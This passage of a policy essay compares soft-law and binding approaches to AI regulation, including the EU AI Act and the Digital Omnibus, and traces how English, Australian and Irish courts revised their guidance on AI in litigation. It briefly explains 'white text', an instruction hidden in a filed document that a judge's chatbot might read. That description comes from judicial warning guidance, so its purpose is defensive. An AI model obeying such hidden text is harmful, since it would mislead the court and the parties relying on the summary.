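Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, argues that a flexible initial approach often becomes permanent. Tim Wu, another law professor, had advised agencies facing a new technology to avoid formal rules and rely on "threats", meaning warnings in guidance documents, letters and the like. Threats are flexible and take little effort to issue, and an agency that uses them avoids locking in a bad rule too early. Cortez replies that they can become weak defaults. Because a threat settles nothing, no deadline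 forces the agency to revisit it, and regulatory inertia usually lasts until a tragedy or another massive failure revives interest.

Cortez's main case is the FDA's policy on medical software. The agency circulated a draft in 1987, though its own history dates the policy to 1989. The draft explained how the FDA would decide whether a computer product was a medical device and how it would regulate those that were. It was still a draft when the FDA withdrew it in 2005. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains that medical software had grown exponentially in number and become more varied and complex, so the draft no longer covered the issues.

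Withdrawing the draft policy did not immediately help. Fish & Richardson's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*, an article by the firm's regulatory lawyers, says the agency erased the policy from its website and left industry "somewhat in the dark" about when software counted as a device. The FDA published draft guidance on mobile apps in July 2011 and finalised it in September 2013. Companies had worked for up to 18 years under an ageing draft, then waited six more for a draft of its successor. The FDA could have revised any of these documents without an act of Congress.

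In the meantime, the FDA formally classified certain types of medical software and set binding requirements for each, so the draft policy was never the only safeguard. The agency also eventually changed its approach, and Cortez's *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* describes a series of "important experiments", including a shift of scrutiny from products to the firms that make them.

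Cortez contrasts the FDA with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications. The FCC also began with threats about how internet providers should treat traffic, but soon turned them into binding rules and enforced them. Cortez recommends using threats this way, as a short first stage before legally binding action. An agency that fears acting too early can experiment with the timing of its rules or with other ways of enforcing them.

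The later history of the FCC's rules makes them a less reassuring model, because they gave the companies that followed them little stability. An appeals court threw out most of the rules in 2014. The FCC adopted stronger ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 after a change of government, and restored them in 2024. Another appeals court struck down the restored rules in January 2025.

Marchant and Cortez can both accept soft law as a first stage. Marchant observes that soft law sometimes "hardens" into regulation, while Cortez wants the agency to plan the second stage instead of hoping for it. Marchant's example of nanotechnology supports Cortez's position. Marchant recalls people insisting, around 2006, that only binding law could govern the field, and notes that in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. That is a good reason not to wait for legislation, but it also means that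 an interim arrangement had lasted fifteen years.

### Binding rules with revision built in

US agencies have reason to avoid rulemaking. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 study by Congress's audit office of 16 rules, which took about four years on average and ranged from about one year to nearly fourteen. The sample is small and old, but the range shows that the formal procedure itself does not require four years. Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the delay to well-funded opponents, who use the comment stage to organise mass objections or prepare a lawsuit.

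A slow legislative procedure matters less if lawmakers don't have to repeat it for every change. The EU avoids some of that repetition through delegated acts, which let the European Commission amend the non-essential parts of a statute. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. That figure is likely to become outdated. To change it, the Commission consults national experts, adopts a new figure and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Either body has three months to object, and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new figure becomes binding. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

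The Commission can use the same procedure to tighten or loosen the rules by adding items to the Act's list of high-risk uses or removing them. Only a full legislative amendment can change the definition of an "AI system". This gives companies some certainty about the core of the law while the details change.

A review clause requires someone to examine a rule by a set date. The Commission must assess the AI Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and most of the rest of the Act every four years. Almost all of the eight main digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024 contain such a clause. But most of these laws specify no figure or event that would require a change, and under all eight the Commission alone decides whether to propose one, so a review can end in a report that nobody acts on. A stronger clause would require the Commission either to propose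 an amendment or to publish its reasons for not doing so.

Sunset clauses put more pressure on lawmakers, because the rule lapses on a fixed date unless they renew it. Utah's 2024 AI statute, which created the office that now runs the state's sandbox, was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators extended it to July 2027, and in the same session they narrowed its requirement that businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Doing nothing would have ended the rule in Utah, the opposite of the FDA's situation in 1989. But a useful protection can also disappear because a legislature is busy or divided.

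In experimental legislation, lawmakers apply a rule for a limited time, or to a limited group, and evaluate it before deciding whether to extend it. Cohen and colleagues propose a version for US agencies called a "policy sandbox," a trial of stricter oversight whose settings the regulator can adjust as results come in. Ordinary regulatory sandboxes, by contrast, usually relax the rules for participants.

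Frequent revision burdens firms, especially small ones without a legal department to follow the changes. Lawmakers can reduce this burden with exemptions, simple templates and longer transition periods. Outdated rules also burden firms, which may pay for precautions that no longer help and miss the ones that do.

None of these tools can fix a law whose basic design turns out to be wrong. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by purpose, with strict rules for uses such as medicine and light ones for the rest. But the same general-purpose model can suggest a diagnosis, write a story or produce software. A delegated act could not have resolved this mismatch. Legislators added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models partly by their capability, which was fairly easy only because the bill had not yet passed.

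### How quickly each responded to generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which gives a common starting point for comparing the three jurisdictions.

| Response | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct, led by Japan (voluntary) | October 2023 | 11 |
| Singapore's draft framework for generative AI (voluntary) | January 2024 | 14 |
| Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* (voluntary) | April 2024 | 17 |
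| Singapore's final framework for generative AI (voluntary) | May 2024 | 18 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models begin to apply | August 2025 | 32 |

The gap is smaller than one would expect from the argument from speed. The EU's statute came into force only two months after Singapore finished its voluntary framework. But the EU happened to have a bill already under negotiation, and the statute took about 40 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021. Companies could also start using the Singaporean and Japanese documents on the day they appeared, while the EU's duties did not apply to developers until a year after the statute came into force.

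A government that takes a year and a half to write voluntary guidance has given up enforceability for a fairly modest gain in time. The speed argument is stronger for courts, because a judge or chief justice can publish a notice within days of seeing a problem.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has since amended its binding AI rules in about eight months. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the resulting Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Supreme Court of Victoria left its first AI guidelines unrevised for about three times as long as the EU took to amend the Act.

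The main change was to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or border control, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

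Legislators tightened other parts of the law. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes two new prohibitions, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both were due to take effect on 2 December 2026. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market also had until that day to start marking AI-generated content.

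The deadline explains much of the speed. Without an amendment, the high-risk duties would have applied six days later. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for postponing them was to first give companies the standards, common specifications and guidelines they needed to comply. The deadline worked rather like a penalty default, since almost nobody wanted what would happen if the talks failed. The postponement also shows how far the binding rule depended on softer documents. Legislators had fixed the duties in 2024, but the technical standards that would turn them into everyday procedures were late.

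The amendment is weaker evidence that binding rules can be improved through experience, because the high-risk duties had never applied and nobody could know which of them worked. Politics also played a part. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser report that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the Commission's decision, and that civil society groups feared losing hard-won protections. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser nonetheless defend changing AI rules as understanding improves, and they criticise both camps for being so sure they are right. They want learning built into every stage of regulation because, they say, legislators find consensus hard to reach and so tend to leave rules alone.

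Because the change came late, companies faced uncertainty. Until the deal in May, an employer using AI to rank job applicants had to prepare for duties that might not begin in August. Those duties will now start to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

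## The case for relying on existing duties

Many lawyers and some judges doubt that AI needs its own instrument, whether soft law or an updatable statute. They argue that the existing duties of accuracy and candour already cover anything a machine drafts, and that a special AI rule adds paperwork and soon goes out of date.

Their usual example is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research the response, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it without checking the cases it cited. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of them. When Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered copies, Mata's side filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up.

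In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to the real judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the invented opinions. The court had no AI rule, but Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gave Castel the main basis for the sanctions. It requires anyone who files a document to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". He treated the lawyers more harshly because they stood by the invented opinions after Avianca had questioned the citations.

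Ordinary procedure exposed the error and punished it, but only because Avianca's lawyers looked for the cited cases. Avianca had to pay for that search, even though the cases did not exist.

### The objections to AI declarations

By then a few federal judges had begun to issue standing orders requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they had checked its output. Later in 2023 the journal *Judicature* published *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, by Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge. They argued that these requirements were unnecessary.

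Grossman, Grimm and Brown argued that the orders were redundant. Rule 11 already covers false citations, and professional rules already require lawyers to be competent, to be candid with the court and to supervise work they delegate. The orders were also hard to obey, because some covered all "AI" and others only the generative kind, and AI is now built into search engines, grammar checkers and legal databases. A lawyer who must say which tool produced which passage may also reveal how the case was prepared, which American law normally lets lawyers keep from the other side. The orders could also discourage people, including those who cannot afford a lawyer, from using tools that make litigation cheaper. They preferred that courts warn everyone about the risks and punish offenders under existing rules.

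These objections are stronger against disclosure than against certification. Ontario's certificate covers every authority, so it doesn't require a definition of AI or reveal how a lawyer works. It can still be criticized for repeating existing duties, but signing it might prompt a busy lawyer to check.

Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings, and five of them, all from people who used AI, cite invented cases. If 100 filers used AI and disclosed it, a judge who checks only their filings will find one bad filing in every 20. If 900 did, the judge will find one in 180, barely better than the one in 200 from checking every filing.

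In November 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sought public comment on a proposed rule about generative AI. Everyone filing a document, with or without a lawyer, would have to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft it or that a human had checked all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis. If the certificate was false, the court could strike out the document and penalise the filer. The lawyers who commented largely opposed the proposal, and the court dropped it in June 2024. The judges reminded filers to check their documents "as the rules already require" and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence.

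The abandoned certificate would have covered the false quotations and false statements of law that the same court complained of in February 2026. We can't know whether signing it would have prevented them, since the lawyers responsible already had a duty to check for such errors.

National rulemaking for the American federal courts has drawn similar complaints. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are moving towards shelving a prominent AI project over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

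### England asks whether rules are needed

In January 2025 the Civil Justice Council, which advises ministers and judges on civil procedure in England and Wales, agreed to set up a working group on lawyers' use of AI for court documents. The Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* describes the group's task as deciding "whether rules are needed" to govern that use. Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, led the group, which included another judge, an academic and representatives of both branches of the legal profession.

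A Civil Justice Council group published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on 17 February 2026. The group counted practice directions as rules and assumed that any softer guidance should come from the bodies that regulate lawyers. It found a good deal of law already in place. The conduct codes for barristers and solicitors forbid them to mislead the court or advance points that are not properly arguable, so a lawyer who relies on an invented case breaches those codes. The group also cited the High Court's 2025 judgment in *Ayinde*, which lists how a court can respond, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and a report to the police.

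Anyone could reply to the consultation until 14 April, according to the Civil Justice Council's *CJC consultation cover sheet* (2026). The group published the outcome in July and its final report, with 15 recommendations, on 29 October. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* and Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) both describe the result, which differs by type of document.

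| Document | Interim proposal, February 2026 | Final recommendation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case (pleadings) | No AI declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | The same |
| Skeleton arguments (written summaries of a side's case) and other advocacy | No AI declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | The same |
| Witness statements that a lawyer prepares and signs | No AI declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | No new rule, unless the lawyer is a witness of fact |
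| Statements by witnesses of fact | For trial, the lawyer declares that AI did not generate or rephrase the content | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert reports | The expert explains any use beyond administrative tasks and names the tools | The expert declares any AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |

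Throughout, the group left out "administrative uses" such as spell-checking, transcription and formatting. It also saw no pressing need for an AI statement in disclosure, when each side hands over relevant documents. Since 2016, judges have allowed software to help find those documents, and the group knew of no dispute over newer AI tools that a court had needed to settle.

### Why evidence needs a declaration and advocacy does not

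A judge can test a legal argument without knowing who wrote it, because the authorities it cites are public, the opponent has every reason to check them, and a named lawyer is responsible for any mistakes. Nobody expects that lawyer to have written every word, since a junior colleague may have written the first draft.

The working group also doubted that a declaration would help. It wrote that as AI becomes part of ordinary legal software, it may become hard to tell when and how a lawyer has used it. A statement that went beyond accepting responsibility might only raise more questions for the court and cause delay. The group pointed to Garfield Law, an English firm that uses an AI platform to draft simple claims. The Solicitors Regulation Authority let the firm operate on strict conditions, including that designated solicitors remain accountable for the work.

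Evidence is different because its value depends on where it came from. Under English rules, a witness statement should already be in the witness's own words where practicable, because the judge wants that person's memory of events. If a chatbot turns "I think the car was going quite fast" into "the vehicle was travelling at excessive speed", the statement contains no fabricated citation or anything else the judge can look up. The witness may read it, find it true and sign it honestly. The interim proposal therefore covered "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence as well as inventing it.

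Experts may properly use AI, so banning AI-generated content would make no sense for them. The group was concerned that an opponent cannot question an undisclosed method, and that undisclosed use could give one side's expert an unfair advantage. In a 2025 survey by Bond Solon, a training company, 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role. The group also cited *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case in which an expert used AI to draft a report and unintentionally submitted false material.

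On a strict version of the existing-duties view, even these declarations are unnecessary. The leading handbook on English civil procedure already says that the rules on witnesses' own words generally appear to rule out drafting with generative AI. The family court has also dealt with an expert's use of AI without a declaration. In *Cornwall Council v M*, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026), a social worker acting as an expert used Microsoft Copilot for assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge could not give the report much weight after finding that AI had influenced a significant part of it. That protected the decision but left the court with little usable evidence from its expert, a problem that an early conversation about AI might have avoided.

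### What changed after consultation

The largest change was in who makes the declaration about a witness statement. In February the group wanted the lawyer to make it, but by October it wanted the witness to. The witness is the person most likely to know how the statement was prepared, since a lawyer may not know that a client tidied up an account in a chatbot before sending it over. Having the witness make the declaration could also work, in principle, where there is no lawyer.

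The test also changed to cover AI that had "generated or influenced" the substance. The wider wording may have come from the consultation, where people worried that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". The group stressed that it cared about the result, not the tool, and this approach should stay useful longer than a list of products.

But "influenced" is vague. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count as influence. A witness who asks a chatbot to summarise old emails before writing a statement may remember events differently, and it isn't clear what that witness should declare. Grossman, Grimm and Brown had complained of similar vagueness in American disclosure orders.

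The group dropped the idea that experts should always name their tools. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, its deputy chair, has since said that experts would have to name them only in exceptional cases. According to Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, the group also decided against making parties ask the court's permission to use AI, which it had suggested in February.

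More surprisingly, the group recommended a new practice direction that would bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy, checking and responsibility, explain the current penalties and give guidance on particular uses of AI. Regulators would consider issuing joint guidance and covering AI in lawyers' training. The group largely accepted that lawyers' duties are sufficient, but still thought somebody should write down how they apply, as the Fifth Circuit had done in a few sentences.

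The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had asked for more than a restatement of old duties. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told New Law Journal that training and good governance "must work alongside new rules on transparency". Lawyers who act for insurers had fewer objections. Weightmans wrote in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026), before the final report appeared, that the likely outcome should reassure them as they adopted AI tools.

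Smith did not wait for a rule before asking expert witnesses to disclose their use of AI. Shortly after the final report came out, the judge asked them to start at once, and warned that those who did not could face searching questions in cross-examination. Smith also said that AI had not changed their duties of independence, objectivity, transparency and competence, and sees disclosure as following from those duties. But experts evidently needed someone to tell them so, and the official guidance on instructing them dates from 2014.

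### Where existing duties run out

Professional duties don't bind litigants in person, who account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database, so the argument that worked in *Mata* does not apply to them in the same way. The gap is narrower in American federal courts, where Rule 11 also applies to unrepresented parties. In England, litigants in person must not knowingly mislead the court, but this duty does not cover those who mislead it because they trusted a chatbot.

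The working group's remit excluded litigants in person. Its interim report explained that they are hard to regulate because nobody licenses them or can strike them off. AI may also be the only legal help they have, so the group did not want to discourage them from using it. A declaration might alert the judge, but litigants might ignore the requirement to make one. Guidance for judges already suggests asking such litigants what checks they have made. So many people raised the subject in the consultation that the group asked the council and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the civil court rules, to consider guidance "as a matter of urgency". Birss has separately suggested a strict page limit for setting out a case, to help judges who struggle with AI-drafted claims, though this would not make the claims more accurate.

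Existing duties also work best against errors that somebody can look up. In *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, a police officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", one that would get the offender the highest sentence. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) says the result drew on what the victim had said but read like advocacy. It contained no invented case to look up. The judges called the officer's conduct "deplorable" but were satisfied that it had not increased the sentence, because the sentencing judge had relied only on facts the victim had given.

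*Gibson* was a criminal case and so outside the working group's remit, but a civil claimant would probably be just as tempted. The court needed no AI rule to condemn the officer, which supports relying on existing duties. But the judges had also seen the officer's instructions to Copilot. Without those instructions, they would have had only an unusually eloquent statement, which the victim would have had little reason to disown. The barristers Dolan and Hill suggest extending the statement of truth that witnesses sign to cover AI.

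Even a declaration on a written statement would miss some AI influence, because it cannot easily capture what a witness rehearses afterwards. In July 2026 a UK trial stopped after it emerged that the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents (So, 2026, *UK trial halts over witness' AI use*).

The Civil Justice Council's recommendations were still with the Civil Procedure Rule Committee on 1 December 2026, according to Keers in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction*. No decision had become public by early December. England and Wales therefore have detailed recommendations but no new rule, nearly two years after the council took up the question.

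Northern Ireland, which has its own courts, has moved faster. Its chief justice signed a practice direction on AI in civil cases on 23 November 2026, to take effect on 6 January 2027. Like the English proposals, it calls for declarations from witnesses and experts. According to Irish Legal News' *Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI*, it also covers litigants in person, who must independently check anything AI helped to produce, without using another AI system to do so. Keers, a barrister, welcomes much of the direction but worries that litigants in person now have the same duties as everyone else but may lack the means to meet them.

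## How courts have revised their AI guidance

Northern Ireland's direction is too new to have been revised, but other courts have been publishing AI guidance since 2023, long enough to compare versions. If such guidance improves as the experimentalist cycle describes, the revisions should refer to results, such as how often filings contained errors or which requirements people could not follow.

The table tracks five sets of guidance and gives the number of months since the previous entry for the same place. It includes a formal review and an interim notice because both help explain the timing of the texts.

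| Version | Months since previous | What changed | Stated reason | Who was consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, December 2023 | – | First guidance for judges | To help judges with the risks of AI | None recorded |
| England and Wales, April 2025 | 16 | Longer glossary, more on bias and misinformation, a new chatbot for judges | AI's growing accessibility and relevance in court | None recorded |
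| England and Wales, 31 October 2025 | 6 | New warnings, including one on hidden text | To assist judges | None recorded |
| England and Wales, 9 October 2026 | 11 | Separate position statement; guidance unchanged | To explain how the judiciary uses and governs AI | None recorded |
| New South Wales, 21 November 2024 | – | First practice note, SC Gen 23 | To set out when AI use is acceptable | Lawyers, after publication |
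| New South Wales, 28 January 2025 | 2 | Some bans relaxed before they took effect | Issues raised in writing and at a briefing | Lawyers |
| New South Wales, 17 November 2025 | 10 | Review opened; text unchanged | The rapid development of AI | Lawyers |
| Victoria, May 2024 | – | First guidelines | To assist lawyers and litigants in person | None recorded |
| Victoria, 14 May 2026 | 24 | Practice note replaced the guidelines | To clarify AI use after a law reform report | Courts, lawyers and community groups, by the Law Reform Commission |
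| Federal Court of Australia, 29 April 2025 | – | Interim notice | Developments expected during 2025 | Consultation opened |
| Federal Court of Australia, 16 April 2026 | 12 | First practice note | To balance the administration of justice with new technology | Lawyers, litigants and other courts |
| Ireland, 1 September 2026 | – | First practice directions | To promote responsible use | None recorded |

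Published texts are good evidence of what changed and when, but weaker evidence of why, because a court publishes only the reasons it chooses to, and judges also learn from their own cases and from colleagues without recording what they learned. If a text has not changed, the court may have forgotten about it, or may have reviewed it and decided to keep it, as New South Wales did in 2025.

### England and Wales

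The English guidance covers the use of AI by judges, their clerks and other court staff. Digital Watch's *UK Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) describes the first version as outlining the main risks and recommending ways to reduce them.

The second version of the guidance came with a new tool, Microsoft's private chatbot Copilot Chat, which a routine software update had added to every judge's devices. The April 2025 announcement, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, told judges that what they typed would stay private while they were logged in to their official accounts, and that all the guidance applied to Copilot Chat. The revision also advised judges to tell litigants that they are responsible for any AI-generated information they put before the court.

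The judiciary replaced this version six months later. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* highlighted new warnings about confidentiality, misinformation and "white text", which is text in the same colour as the page that a person can't see but an AI system can read. A party could use it to hide an instruction in a document that a judge might ask a chatbot to summarise. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) took the short gap between versions as a sign of how fast AI was developing, and noted that hallucinations had recently been causing problems for the judiciary.

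The documents themselves give less explanation for the revisions. The opening paragraphs of the October *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) largely repeat those of the April version (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). Each introduction names the document it replaces and says that the guidance sets out key risks, but neither describes judges' experience with the previous version.

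The revisions may still be good. A warning about white text is most useful before a hidden instruction has misled a judge, so waiting for data would defeat its purpose. But drafters can make this kind of revision only if they have already heard of the danger. They do not learn from it which of their existing warnings judges find useful or ignore.

In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for the senior judges and officials who decide how the courts adopt AI. It describes a "cautious but positive" approach, with strict safeguards and robust testing of tools. The statement left in place the guidance for individual judges, which was almost a year old. If the judiciary publishes the results of its testing, the next version could draw on them.

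### New South Wales

Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, chose stricter rules. The original practice note, reproduced in full in the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024), banned using generative AI to write or rephrase affidavits, witness statements and character references, and required each document to state that nobody had used AI in that way. Experts needed the court's permission to draft a report with AI. Anyone who used it for written submissions had to verify in the document that every authority existed, was accurate and was relevant.

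The Supreme Court of New South Wales published the note more than ten weeks before it was to take effect. In the meantime, it invited lawyers to a briefing on 2 December and asked them to send questions in advance (Supreme Court of New South Wales, 2024). Some objected. In *‘Not a substitute’*, Neilson (2024) reported that Bell defended the bans as a way to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of the profession. Bell also said they would apply to closed systems, which keep what users enter within a controlled environment, as well as open ones.

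The Supreme Court of New South Wales described the resulting amendments as minor in its notice of 28 January, *AI Practice Note* (2025), but a comparison of the two texts suggests that at least one was not. The original paragraph 9 barred law firms from entering subpoenaed documents into any generative AI program, even a private one. The amended text, in the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), allows this if the person running the case is satisfied that the material will stay in a controlled environment, will not be used to train any AI model and will generally be used only in that case.

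Other edits also eased the rules. The original note forbade using generative AI to check citations, while the amended one forbids relying solely on AI to check them. A new sentence allows AI in work merely preparatory to drafting a witness's affidavit. The rule on chronologies, however, became slightly stricter. The original definition of generative AI excluded software that builds chronologies, so none of the restrictions applied to it. The amended note lists building them as a permitted use, subject to the confidentiality conditions.

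This is the clearest example of feedback changing a text in any of the five histories, and the process took about ten weeks. But the rules had not yet applied to anyone, so lawyers could report only the problems they expected. The court had also invited comments only from the legal profession. The relaxed paragraph helps firms that can pay for a closed system and assess its supplier's terms. It helps a litigant in person with a free chatbot much less, although the note binds both.

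Even a good amendment can require other courts to update their own guidance. The District Court automatically follows the Supreme Court's text, so it had nothing to rewrite. The Land and Environment Court kept its own version, which took effect on 3 February 2025. According to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), the court replaced it on 12 February, probably to catch up with the Supreme Court's changes.

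The following August, with the rules in force, Bell told barristers that some of the original concerns had grown, according to Neilson (2025), *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule*. Bell counted at least 23 more cases in Australian courts and tribunals in the two years since the first, *Nash v Director of Public Prosecutions*. Bell was "unapologetic" about the cautious approach, but accepted that better technology might deal with some of the concerns.

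The number of cases explains Bell's worry, but it cannot show whether the practice note works, because the count covers the whole country and the note had been in force in one state for less than seven months. The number also rises when more people use AI or judges get better at spotting false citations.

Bell opened a formal review in November 2025 to meet the note's promise of periodic review, which had set no date. *Use of Generative AI* (Bell, 2025), the notice of the review, gave lawyers until 18 December to comment. It cited new literature from the past year, including a review by a research centre at UNSW Sydney and three of Bell's own speeches. It also called the text of November 2024 an "exposure draft", meaning a draft published for comment, though that text says the court had "issued" it. If the court did regard it as a draft, the January amendments look more like the end of the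 drafting than a revision.

The review then slowed. On 9 June 2026, nearly six months after comments closed, the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed the practice note as under review. The Local Court of New South Wales had meanwhile begun applying it on 12 January. The note still gave Google Bard as an example of a generative AI program, although Google had renamed it Gemini nine months before the note was first issued.

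### Victoria

Victoria's May 2024 guidelines were milder. They encouraged people to check AI-generated text and, where appropriate, to tell the court and the other side that they had used AI. They also encouraged litigants in person and witnesses to say which tool they had used. The County Court adopted the guidelines that July, but the state's other courts did not.

The court guidelines changed after an outside body, the Victorian Law Reform Commission, examined them. Its report on AI in courts is dated October 2025 and reached Parliament in February 2026. The report's chapter on guidance, *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*, draws on a census of lawyers by their regulator. Only 29.1% of those surveyed had read the court guidelines, but 96% agreed that they had a duty to make sure their use of AI met their professional obligations, and 80.3% agreed that insufficient guidance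 was a risk.

If the same lawyers answered both questions, at least half of them (80.3% + 70.9% − 100% = 51.2%) considered insufficient guidance a risk but had not read the court's guidelines. Some may have had other kinds of guidance in mind, such as their employer's policy. Still, the court's problem seems to have been publicity at least as much as drafting.

The Commission's recommendations on the guidelines mostly concerned drafting. It wanted a clearer scope, updated principles, directions on preparing court documents, and the same guidelines across Victoria's courts. The court followed much of this within three months of the report reaching Parliament. Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users* (2026) compares the old text, the report and the new practice note. The definitions now separate public AI tools from closed ones, the rules cover witnesses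 and experts, and the steps for checking AI output follow the Commission's almost word for word. The change from guidelines to a practice note may also help with the readership problem, because a judge can consider a breach when deciding who pays costs.

The new note also no longer generally encourages court users to disclose their use of AI, although they must be able to explain it if the court asks. According to Hall & Wilcox, this fits the Commission's view that "disclosure is less meaningful than checking accuracy". A separate practice note still requires experts in criminal trials to disclose their use of AI.

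The Commission's tables compare what courts in Canada, the Caribbean, Singapore, New Zealand and elsewhere require, and some of that wording ended up in Victoria's practice note. Alberta's courts require people to verify AI-generated submissions with "meaningful human control", and Singapore's expect court users to be able to identify the specific portions that AI produced. Victoria's note has almost the same wording on both points. New South Wales' list of ways in which AI must not change a witness's evidence also reappeared almost unchanged in the Civil Justice Council group's interim proposal for England in February 2026.

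Courts are therefore learning from one another's texts, which saves drafting time and spreads good ideas. But the experimentalist cycle also requires comparing results. The Commission's tables do not show whether filings in Alberta became more accurate after the court imposed its requirement, so Victoria could not have known whether the rule it was copying worked.

The Supreme Court of Victoria has some experience of its own, though mostly as a user of AI. In a speech on 26 May 2026, published by the court, Chief Justice Richard Niall described trials with judges and staff. They found AI more valuable for targeted tasks and for material they already knew, and less suitable for work that would need a lot of checking. The limitations they found also gave them "useful insights" into how lawyers use the tools. Niall linked the new practice note and guidelines to the Commission's report and did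 not attribute any particular provision to the trials. In Victoria's separate guidelines for judicial officers, however, the court says it intends to review them as technology and its own experience change, though it gives no date.

Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026) counts four Australian courts that issued guidance drawing on the Commission's report within four months of the report reaching Parliament. This overstates the report's influence on the Federal Court, whose consultation closed before the Commission finished the report. The court's practice note cites the report only once, on the risks of closed AI tools.

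### The Federal Court of Australia and Ireland

The Federal Court of Australia consulted before it issued any detailed rules. In the interim, its *Notice to the Profession* (2025) told people to use AI consistently with their existing duties and to disclose that use if a judge or registrar asked. The court invited comments until 13 June 2025 from lawyers, litigants without lawyers and the public, a wider group than New South Wales had consulted.

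The lawyers who replied disagreed with one another. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, South Australia's law society wanted mandatory disclosure and restrictions like those in New South Wales, while Western Australia's opposed both. The Law Council of Australia, which represents 16 law societies and bar associations, supported a practice note but took no position on its contents because its members were divided.

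The result, the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), falls between the two positions. Nobody has to declare AI use in ordinary legal submissions unless the court asks, but the person responsible must have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the argument. Disclosure is compulsory for some evidence, for example when a witness relied on an AI summary to make a statement of fact. The court's *Notice to the Profession* (2026) mentions internal and external consultations on the practice note but does not say what they changed. It also proposes a symposium on AI in the court's cases.

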